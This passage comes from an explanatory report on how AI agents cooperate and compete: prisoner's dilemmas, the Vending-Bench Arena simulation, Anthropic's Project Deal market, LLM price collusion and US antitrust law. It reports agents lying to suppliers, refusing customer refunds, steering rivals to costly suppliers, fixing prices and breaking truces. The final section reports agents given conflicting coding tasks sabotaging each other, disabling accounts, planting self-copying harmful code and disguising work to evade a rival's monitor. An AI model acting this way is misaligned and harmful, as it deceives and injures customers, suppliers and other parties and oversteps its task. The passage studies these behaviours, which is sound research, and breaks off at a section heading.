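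Copies could use their similarity to cooperate instead. Suppose an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its partner will do, and believes the two choices will match with probability p. Sharing is then worth 3p and grabbing is worth p + 5(1 − p), so the agent should share when p is above 5/7, or about 71%, even if the two meet only once. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since the agent's choice does not cause its partner's. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that telling models about their similarity to a partner can lead them to cooperate. Without this information, eight of the nine models it tested, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, defected almost every time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma; the exception was GPT-4o, the oldest. Anthropic's agents were copies of one another, but it is unclear whether they knew this or used it.

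Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' prompts, motivations and willingness to collaborate. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma could already communicate, but that alone was not enough to make them cooperate.

### Does stronger reasoning make agents less cooperative?

A selfish agent has to work out that free-riding earns it more, so better reasoning could make agents less cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in a public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. The endowment and multiplier were the same as in the four-agent example. In each round, the agents first chose between two groups, only one of which let members reward or punish one another. The prompt explained the rules but gave the agents no goal. The first four models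 in the table are ordinary language models, and the rest are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The third column shows how often agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free-riding | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
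| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

All the ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the difference may be due to the company's training rather than to reasoning. The best comparison is between versions of o3-mini, which contributed more at higher reasoning effort, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. That trend is also uncertain, because the high-effort version was run only once, as was o1-preview.

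A group can also contribute far more than another and still earn less, as Llama agents did compared with GPT-4o agents. A reward token cost the giver one token and gave the recipient one, so it cost the group nothing. A punishment token cost the giver one and the recipient three. Without punishment, the Llama agents' contributions would have earned them about 51 tokens per round. They earned about 4 fewer, probably because of punishment. GPT-4o agents never punished anyone. People in a similar experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more than they rewarded, whereas every model preferred rewards. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence, although rewards also cost the group less than punishment.

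Newer tests suggest that reasoning makes agents respond more closely to incentives, which can increase or reduce cooperation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compared older, non-reasoning models with the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which tended to give more weight to their partner's strategy. In a "harmony game", where cooperating is also best for the agent itself, only the reasoning models cooperated every time, though that part of the experiment had just one run per model in each condition. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that models with more reasoning effort behaved more as its formal model of incentives predicted, including when similarity made cooperation worthwhile.

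The models that defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning, also played under rules that rewarded cooperation, such as repeating the game. Under these rules, they mostly justified their decisions at least partly by self-interest. They cooperated even more when the experimenters simulated a population in which the most successful models became more common. A capable selfish agent may therefore be a reliable partner only when the setting rewards cooperation.

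The largest test on 2026 models is Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), in which 25 models played 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the test server. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, GPT-5.4 48.4% and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Which company developed a model accounted for more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did. The version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasoned before answering cooperated 26.5% of the time, and the ordinary version 28.5%.

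Affonso also reports a 33-fold decline in cooperation across OpenAI's generations, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but these models belong to different size classes. Cooperation fell eightfold from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated almost as often as GPT-4o Mini. Cooperation rose across Google's models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Neither trend fits a simple rule that more capable models cooperate less.

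The last round separated models that had behaved alike until then. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases through round nine but never in round ten, when defecting is the selfish choice because nobody can retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, since their reasoning mentioned fairness even in the last round, but acknowledges that they may not have applied backward induction. The difference matters to a principal because an agent that cooperates only because it missed the chance to gain by defecting may stop cooperating in a newer version that reasons further ahead.

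## Competing for the same customers

When two sellers serve the same customers, a sale for one is often a lost sale for the other. A seller can win customers by charging less or stocking better products, but it can also lie to suppliers, mislead its rival or refuse refunds. Much of the evidence on which of these tactics agents choose comes from *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, which helped Anthropic run its office shop.

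### A year beside a rival's machine

Each agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It looks for wholesalers online, negotiates with them by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Its sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries arrive late, and customers write to demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to the prompt, the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end, and it should do whatever it takes to increase it.

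In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email, pay and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each separately. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 round, the agents knew their rivals were also AI agents but not which models they were, because they went by human aliases. Agents could complain to management about one another. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every complaint got the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and that management never intervened.

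The Arena prompt also contains a threat. In the version for Claude Mythos Preview, each agent is "competing against other agents managing their own vending machines at the same location", and the less profitable ones face shutdown. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for that model, quotes this version.

An agent scored only on its own balance has no direct interest in whether a rival ends the year with $3,000 or $7,000. In the terms of the test server example, it gives the rival's success a weight of w = 0. The threat of shutting down the less profitable agents makes w negative, because a rival's loss then improves the agent's own chances of avoiding shutdown. Even an agent with w = 0 may want its rival to pay more for stock, because a seller with higher costs cannot cut its prices as far.

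### Price cuts and broken truces

Suppose two agents run neighbouring machines that together sell 40 cans a day, a can costs the seller $1.00, and customers always buy from the cheaper machine. If both charge $2.50, each sells 20 cans and makes $30 a day. An agent that drops its price to $2.40 sells all 40 and makes $56, while its rival makes nothing. If the rival matches the new price, both make $28, and either could gain again by dropping to $2.30. The price keeps falling towards $1.00 unless one of them stops undercutting the other.

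The agents can stop this by agreeing on a minimum price, at their customers' expense, but each then has a reason to break the agreement. While the rival still charges $2.50, an agent that undercuts it makes $26 a day more than it would by keeping the agreement. If the rival retaliates and the price falls to $1.20, each makes only $4 a day, $26 less than under the agreement. A day of undetected cheating therefore offsets about one day of price war. In a simulation that lasts a year, an agent that breaks the agreement early will probably earn less than if it had kept it, provided the rival notices quickly and keeps its price low.

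In July, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 played six games. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. GPT-5.6 Sol may have started the cheating, because *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) describes how it persuaded its rivals to accept a minimum price and then immediately undercut them.

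That article also names the wrong winner. It says Opus 5 won the competition with $11,182, but that was the average balance Opus 5 reached when it ran a machine alone. TechRepublic also presents the figure as a result of competitive play, although it later mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol won.

Comparing the two versions shows roughly how much rivals cost each agent. The table includes a later round of four games from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

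| Model and round | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| GPT-6 Sol, September | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7, September | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Opus 5 broke the most agreements and also lost the most compared with its solo result. This might be because its rivals stopped trusting it, but the evidence is weak. Its solo balance is uncertain by about $2,100 either way, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by about $1,300, so Opus 5 may not have been the better solo player. The three agents in the September round did not collude, yet two of them lost about a quarter of their solo earnings.

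The April 2026 round had a similar reversal. Running a machine alone, Claude Opus 4.7 earned $10,937 on average, 45% more than GPT-5.5's $7,524. In the Arena, GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices when it negotiated with suppliers and refunded every customer who asked, while Opus 4.7 invented quotes and paid none of the hundreds of refunds its customers requested. Andon Labs later cited the earlier GPT models as its example of agents that score well without misconduct, though GPT-5.5 did join price cartels.

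### Lies that need no rival

An agent's profit depends heavily on what it pays for stock, and several models lied to get a lower price. Andon Labs regards asking for a discount as normal negotiation, but counts citing prices that nobody charged the agent as lying. Because models also misremember prices, a false statement counts as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

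In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. It also claimed that this distributor had supplied it for months, when it had been about three weeks. Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler to match a price of $2.45, then told a different supplier that the wholesaler was already charging $2.45, when the real price was $2.55. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods that it hadn't been charged for.

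In all the examples with prices, the agent was running a machine alone, so rival sellers cannot have caused these lies. Even without rivals, an agent and its supplier have opposed interests over the price, and every cent the agent saves adds to its score. Competition may still make such lies more frequent. Testing this would require counting the lies the same model tells with and without rivals.

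Competition gives an agent rivals to deceive. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in an earlier Arena round, Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

Claude Fable 5 proposed a more ambitious plan in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It would become a competitor's wholesaler, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Suppose Fable 5 buys cans for $1.00 and resells them to the competitor for $1.80. If both charge customers $2.00, Fable 5 makes $1.00 on each can it sells and 80 cents on each can the competitor sells, while the competitor makes 20 cents. The competitor cannot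 start a price war because it loses money on any can sold below $1.80.

Selling stock to a rival can help both sides, because the rival is better off with expensive cans than with an empty machine. The sale becomes exploitative if the rival agrees only because the seller has misled it about other suppliers. An agent that combined Opus 4.6's bad advice with Fable 5's plan could make a rival dependent on it and then profit from that dependence.

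### Customers whom the score leaves out

Customers who buy faulty goods have little power over the agents. Unless an unhappy customer buys less in future, a refund only lowers the agent's score. In the July round, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over its six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens, since it saw no clear penalty.

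Ignoring customers saved little money, though. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds cost it about $109 per game, or 1.5% of its final balance, if they were spread over the same six games. It treated its customers far better than Opus 5 did and still finished about $400 ahead.

Results from other models do not settle whether misconduct increases profit. GPT-6 Astra has the highest balance of any model running a machine alone, $15,515, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. But GPT-6 Sol, which did lie, made 50% more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 used none of its predecessors' deceptive tactics and also performed worse. These models differ in many ways besides honesty, including how well they find suppliers and plan ahead. A better test would run one model twice, with and without an instruction to be honest.

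### Is it only a game?

A model that recognises a simulation may treat it as a game in which nobody gets hurt, so its behaviour there may not predict how it would act in a real business. The prompt encourages this attitude by telling agents to do whatever it takes. Claude's generous discounts to real customers in Anthropic's office shop also support this objection. But the shop ran on older models and had no competitor, and its customers could argue with the agent until it gave in.

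Andon Labs has tried to reduce the problem by making the simulation more realistic. It based the dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and costly refund requests on its experience with real vending machines. A Latent Space interview with its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, compares a model's doubts about whether it is in a test to the question of whether people are living in a simulation. If models can never be certain, their ability to recognise a game is not a reliable safeguard, because a model that behaves badly whenever it believes it is in a simulation will sometimes be wrong and cheat a real supplier.

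The objection also does not explain why models behaved so differently under similar rules. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did not lie to suppliers. Opus 5.5 did, but it considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time. If these models also recognised the simulation, recognising it was not enough to make them ruthless. They may have been less aware of it than the others, but nothing in their results suggests this.

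Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar schemes. A model that considers the market imaginary has little reason to worry about the law, unless it is playing a cautious businessman. TechFeed points out that a few days before these results came out, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. Both findings can be true, because a low rate across many ordinary tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a year-long contest that rewards only money.

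The Arena is therefore good evidence of how these models act when someone tells them to win at any cost and nobody enforces the rules. A company that gives its purchasing agent a different prompt and checks the agent's emails could see quite different behaviour.

### Haggling for other people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents in a market with real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received a budget of $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. In the market whose results were binding, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees afterwards exchanged the items, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

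When two agents agree to a deal, every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. To test whether a more capable agent gets a better price, Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had a fifty-fifty chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees did not know about this until the end.

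Those with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. They also got better prices. Anthropic compared sales of the same items across the four runs with a model that can be written as

price = item's usual price + run effect + 2.68 × (Opus seller) − 2.45 × (Opus buyer),

where each bracket is 1 if Opus represented that side and 0 if Haiku did. An Opus seller therefore got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Between the two extremes, an Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer and a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer, the estimated difference is $5.13, or about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. In one pair of runs, the same employee sold the same broken bicycle to the same colleague for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. The estimates may be somewhat too high, because agents chose their own deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

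The two effects almost cancel out when both sides have the same model. By this formula, two Opus agents would agree on a price only 23 cents higher than two Haiku agents would. The price advantage comes from having a better agent than the other side, so it would largely disappear if everyone upgraded. The additional deals are a different kind of benefit because both the buyer and the seller can gain from a voluntary sale.

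Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference to the price. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the effect was not statistically significant after accounting for that. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies did affect their agents' results. Colleagues were trading spare belongings in a friendly market, so aggressive tactics might matter more among companies with larger sums at stake.

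The employees with the weaker agent mostly did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, employees rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run. This group is too small to show that people were indifferent, since the true share who would prefer Opus could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

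The difference was also easy to overlook, since roughly $2.50 per deal over about five deals per person comes to less than $15. Even so, the survey showed employees the results of all four runs side by side, whereas a customer in a real market sees only the deals their agent made and cannot tell what a better agent would have got.

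## When competing agents coordinate prices

The agents in Vending-Bench Arena agreed on minimum prices but often broke the agreements. In other experiments, agents told only to maximise their own profit kept prices high for hundreds of rounds, sometimes without exchanging messages.

### When a high price can last

Economists often study this problem with the Bertrand game. Several sellers with the same costs offer identical goods and set their prices at the same time. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the market equally. Suppose a unit costs 10, and 24 customers each buy one if the price is at most 16. If three sellers charge 16, each sells 8 units and makes a profit of 48. A seller that drops to 15.99 sells all 24 and makes almost 144, so sellers keep undercutting each other until the price reaches cost, as with the neighbouring vending machines.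 Two sellers are enough for this result if they play only once.

If they meet repeatedly, the prospect of losing future profits can support a high price, by the same argument as on the test server. Suppose n sellers share a total profit of Π in each round. If any of them undercuts the others, the price falls to cost for good and nobody earns anything after that. With the same weight δ on the next round as before, a seller compares

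keeping the price: Π/n + δΠ/n + δ²Π/n + … = Π/(n(1 − δ))

undercutting now: Π, then nothing.

Keeping the price is at least as good when n(1 − δ) ≤ 1, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. Price coordination is harder to sustain in a larger group because each seller has a smaller share of sales to lose and more of the others' sales to take.

Π does not appear in the result, so sellers patient enough to hold a price of 16 are also patient enough to hold 11. The theory gives the conditions for a high price to last but does not predict which price the sellers will choose or how they will settle on it without talking.

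The sellers also have to notice cheating quickly. If the others need one extra round to react, a seller that undercuts them collects Π twice, and the threshold rises to √(1 − 1/n), or 0.82 for three sellers and 0.94 for eight. A public list of current prices helps customers find the cheapest seller, but it also lets sellers detect undercutting without this delay.

### Measuring collusion

The usual measure is the collusion index,

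Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the sellers' average profit, πᴺ is their profit at the competitive equilibrium, and πᴹ is what each would make if a monopolist set all the prices. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. In the example above, three sellers charging 13 make 24 each instead of 48, so the index is 0.5. Most experiments use slightly different products instead of identical ones, so a small price cut attracts only some of the customers and sellers make a modest profit even when they compete.

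A low index can result from very high prices as well as from fierce competition. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers in which the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. When all four sellers used OpenAI's small model GPT-5 Nano, the average index was −0.15, even though the average price was 2.62. The sellers charged so much that they lost sales and made little money, and their customers were worse off than under a monopoly.

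### Agreeing in private and matching in public

In August 2026, Anthropic reported Bertrand games with three to eight agents, each paying the same wholesale price of 10 and trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

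Anthropic then removed all direct channels. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board and matched them to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, and presents it as an example of how competition can disappear when agents all behave alike.

Matching prices alone do not show collusion, though, because sellers in a perfectly competitive Bertrand game also charge identical prices, at or just above cost. Agents that all charged 10.01 would have been competing as hard as they could, unlike agents that all charged 15. Anthropic does not report the prices, the number of games or how long the agents kept to their agreements, so readers cannot calculate the index.

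Agents have also formed cartels when bidding. Ghaemi's survey of this research, *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, describes a simulation by Agrawal and colleagues (2025) in which agents traded in auctions and could chat. They negotiated agreements, took turns winning, and punished defectors by returning to competitive bidding for a while. Taking turns lets bidders share the gains when only one can win each auction, but the others have to trust that their turn will come. Sellers in an ordinary shop don't have to wait for a turn, because those with the same price can share the customers in every round. Ghaemi does not report how often the agents formed such cartels.

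### High prices without a message

Research on pricing programs that collude without communicating began before language models. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much profit to expect from each price in each situation. Their programs settled on prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other also charged less for several rounds, then gradually returned to the high price. Later researchers questioned whether this was coordination. Abada and Lambin (2023) found that programs can get stuck at high prices because they have not explored enough alternatives.

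Some evidence comes from real markets. Lee reports that Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that, in local markets with two competitors, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. If the software had simply been better at finding profitable prices, one adopter should have been enough to raise margins.

Q-learning programs need long and costly training, and competitors can exploit them. Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 rounds, the agents saw both sellers' recent prices and their own sales and profits. They also read the plans and insights they had written for themselves in the previous round. They could not communicate, and nobody told them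 that their competitor was a computer program.

The experimenters compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first repeated this and warned against actions that would undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but profits were close to a monopoly's with the first, while the second gave a profit index of about 0.55. The agents said that lower prices sell more every time the experimenters asked, so the second prompt gave them no new information. A company could therefore raise its prices considerably by choosing wording that looks harmless.

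In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment using GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. The index was about 0.43, so the newer model still set prices above the competitive level but captured less of the available profit than GPT-4 had.

The study also included auctions in which two bidders valued an item equally, so competition should drive the winning bid up to the item's full value. When told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, the bidders held back without any chat, and each kept an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value. When told that higher bids win more often, they each kept 0.6%.

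### Did the agents fear a price war?

If the threat of retaliation kept prices high, concern about price wars should appear in the agents' plans. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in those plans mentioned price wars, but almost all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent choose its price again. The price rose by 0.039 on average, and it fell by 0.038 when the sentence was about undercutting the competitor. They erased the agent's insights in both cases, so the erasure cannot explain why the prices moved in opposite directions. The written plans influenced prices, though the effect was small compared with the monopoly markup of 0.92.

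The evidence that agents actually punished price cuts is weaker. With the first prompt, a seller's price depended on the previous round roughly as follows:

price = constant + 0.48 × (own last price) + 0.10 × (competitor's last price).

When the competitor cut its price by 10 cents, the seller lowered its own by about 1 cent in the next round, and eventually by about 2 cents if the cut lasted. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a system of rewards and punishments. But an ordinary competitor also charges less when its rival does. Under this market's demand formula, a seller that cared only about the current round would respond to a 10-cent cut by lowering its price about 4 cents. The agents cut less than that, so the pattern could just as well reflect slow adjustment.

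Another result is hard to reconcile with a carefully calculated threat. Fish and colleagues told some agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which should make future losses deter them less. Their average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 without this instruction. However, the prompt did not specify how much less later profits were worth, and agents given the instruction mentioned price wars more often, so it may have made them think more about the future.

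### Agreement, coordination or similarity

The same high price can have three causes. In an explicit agreement, the sellers communicate and commit to a price or a division of the market. In tacit coordination, they do not communicate, but each keeps its price high because it expects the others to respond to what it does. Finally, the sellers may be copies of one model that make the same choice for the same reasons, and would do so even if they ignored one another. In both of Fish and colleagues' main treatments, the two sellers ran on the same model with the same prompt, so high prices could partly reflect this similarity.

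Prices alone are seldom enough to tell these apart. An experimenter can change the market and see what happens:

| Change | Explicit agreement | Tacit coordination | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the private channel | Prices fall, unless sellers coordinate another way | No change | No change |
| Hide competitors' prices | Cheating becomes safe, so prices tend to fall | Prices fall | Little change |
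| Force one seller to cut its price | Others complain or retaliate | Others cut by more than is profitable that round, then return | Others ignore it or compete normally |
| Replace copies with different models | Prices may stay high | Prices may stay high | Prices spread apart |

The agents kept matching prices after Anthropic stopped them from messaging each other. To tell whether they were tacitly coordinating or pricing alike because they were similar, Anthropic would have had to hide the agents' listings from one another, force a price cut or mix different models.

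Lee mixed sellers that used the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds, and the table shows results for the last 50.

| Four sellers | Average collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| All Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| All DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 |
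| All GPT-5 Nano | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Some of the sellers' behaviour was plainly due to similarity. In the first round, before any seller had seen a competitor's price, every Gemini seller charged 3.00 and every Claude seller 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model, so these prices cannot have been responses to one another. In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, the price then stayed at 3.00, far above the monopoly level. Each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned at competitive prices, although by Lee's demand formula any one seller could have raised its profit in a single round from about 0.03 to 0.54 by dropping its price to 1.80. The agents described the outcome as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but it harmed both them and their customers.

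Sellers did not have to use the same model to reach high prices, however. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers came closer to monopoly profits than four copies of either. The market with one of each model was close to competitive, but it included GPT-5 Nano, whose prices rarely settled in any market. Markets without GPT-5 Nano had an average index of 0.66 with two models and 0.58 with only one. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026), which had pairs of firms choose quantities, also found little difference between pairs using the same model and pairs using models from different companies. Requiring competitors to use different models would therefore be an unreliable safeguard.

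The settled prices also don't seem to depend on a credible threat of retaliation. After the first 30 rounds, when a competitor had just undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. The sellers wrote about stability and cooperation in many of their plans, but they mostly seem to have stopped adjusting their prices. These models ran with reasoning off or minimal, and agents that think further ahead may rely more on threats.

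### What competition law prohibits

US law treats the three cases differently because it mainly prohibits agreements, not high prices. In *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, the Justice Department's acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, addressed pricing software in a May 2026 speech. Hogan Lovells' *DOJ antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases* reports the department's position that agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids are illegal whether they use software or ordinary conversation. At the time of the speech, the department had not yet brought a criminal case involving an algorithmic pricing tool. To win one, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that competitors agreed, as Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code* notes.

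The messages between Anthropic's agents would be strong evidence if human managers had written them. Their value as evidence is less clear if the managers only told their agents to maximise profit and never saw the messages. Ghaemi argues that a law built around human intent and agreement fits this case poorly. A merchant might even ask a model beforehand whether it would collude and be told no, as Fish and colleagues found with GPT-4. Glad has warned companies not to rely on their ignorance: "'The model did it' is not compliance". That warning describes what prosecutors expect of companies, but it does not settle whether an agreement between two agents is an agreement between their principals.

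Tacit coordination is generally legal if each seller sets its price independently. But it can look much like a secret agreement from the outside, so the outcome of a case may depend on how much evidence a plaintiff needs at the start. According to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), a complaint in federal court generally has to include facts that exclude the possibility of independent action.

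California has lowered this requirement for cases under its own antitrust law, the Cartwright Act. According to the California Legislature's analysis of *AB 325*, which passed in 2025, a complaint needs only facts that make an agreement plausible and does not have to rule out independent action. A plaintiff who suspects that two sellers' agents have colluded therefore has a better chance of getting a case started and obtaining the agents' messages and plans, but must still prove an agreement to win.

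The same law covers competitors that use the same pricing tool. The California Legislature's *AB 325* makes it illegal to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* quotes the definition, which covers any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The law also prohibits coercing someone to adopt the price such a tool recommends. An early draft would have banned tools that use competitors' non-public data, but lawmakers dropped that provision, so sharing a tool is not illegal in itself. The law does not affect a company's own proprietary tool, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*.

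Two shops that independently choose the same language model fall between these cases. If their agents read each other's prices, the model might fit the broad definition of a common pricing algorithm, but the shops would not be breaking these provisions without a conspiracy or coercion. Their legal position changes if they choose the model because they expect it to keep both their prices high. In a March 2025 court filing about MultiPlan, a company that sets payments for health insurers, the Justice Department argued that competitors' joint use of one pricing algorithm can be illegal in itself, even if they do not always use it the same way. Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* reports this filing and a November 2025 settlement that bars RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, from using real-time, detailed pricing data.

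Even when investigators know that prices are too high, they may blame the wrong seller if they look for the one that gained most. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini started with higher prices and pulled the market price up. DeepSeek then settled about six cents below Gemini and captured 87% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have given it, compared with 59% for Gemini.

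## Agents given incompatible instructions

The sellers in these markets had opposed interests from the start, but agents can also come into conflict without anyone intending it, when two people give them incompatible instructions. For example, one employee might tell an agent to rewrite a program in one language while a colleague, unaware of this, tells another agent to rewrite it in a different one.

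### One program, three languages

In August 2026, Anthropic ran an experiment in which AI agents received incompatible instructions. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, worked on the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) on a fourth machine. One agent had to convert it to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Each model went through 120 four-hour episodes.

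Each instruction was harmless on its own. But the application needed only one live backend, so an agent that deployed its version replaced another's. This looked like interference to the agent whose version was replaced, and all the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose.

The agents then tried to protect their work. In their written reasoning, they mention monitoring programs that check whether the right version is running. The agent that sets up such a program may consider it purely defensive, but restoring one version removes another, which the rival sees as a new attack. Once both agents have automated this, their versions can keep replacing each other without further decisions by either agent. This resembles the security dilemma in international relations, in which one state's defences look to its neighbours like preparations for war.

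The agents then began to sabotage one another. They disabled rivals' accounts, repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's work, some of which could copy itself. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version look like the TypeScript one so that the rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

Agents can overwrite each other's work without fighting. In an engineering project at Anthropic, a team of agents building a compiler got stuck trying to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Each agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Any agent's fix helped them all, so an agent whose fix disappeared lost only effort, whereas in the rewriting experiment a rival's success meant the agent's own failure.

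Each agent had a legitimate instruction to change the server, so it could have considered the more innocent explanation that whoever else was changing it had one too. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 behaved worst and repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals.

### How the fights ended

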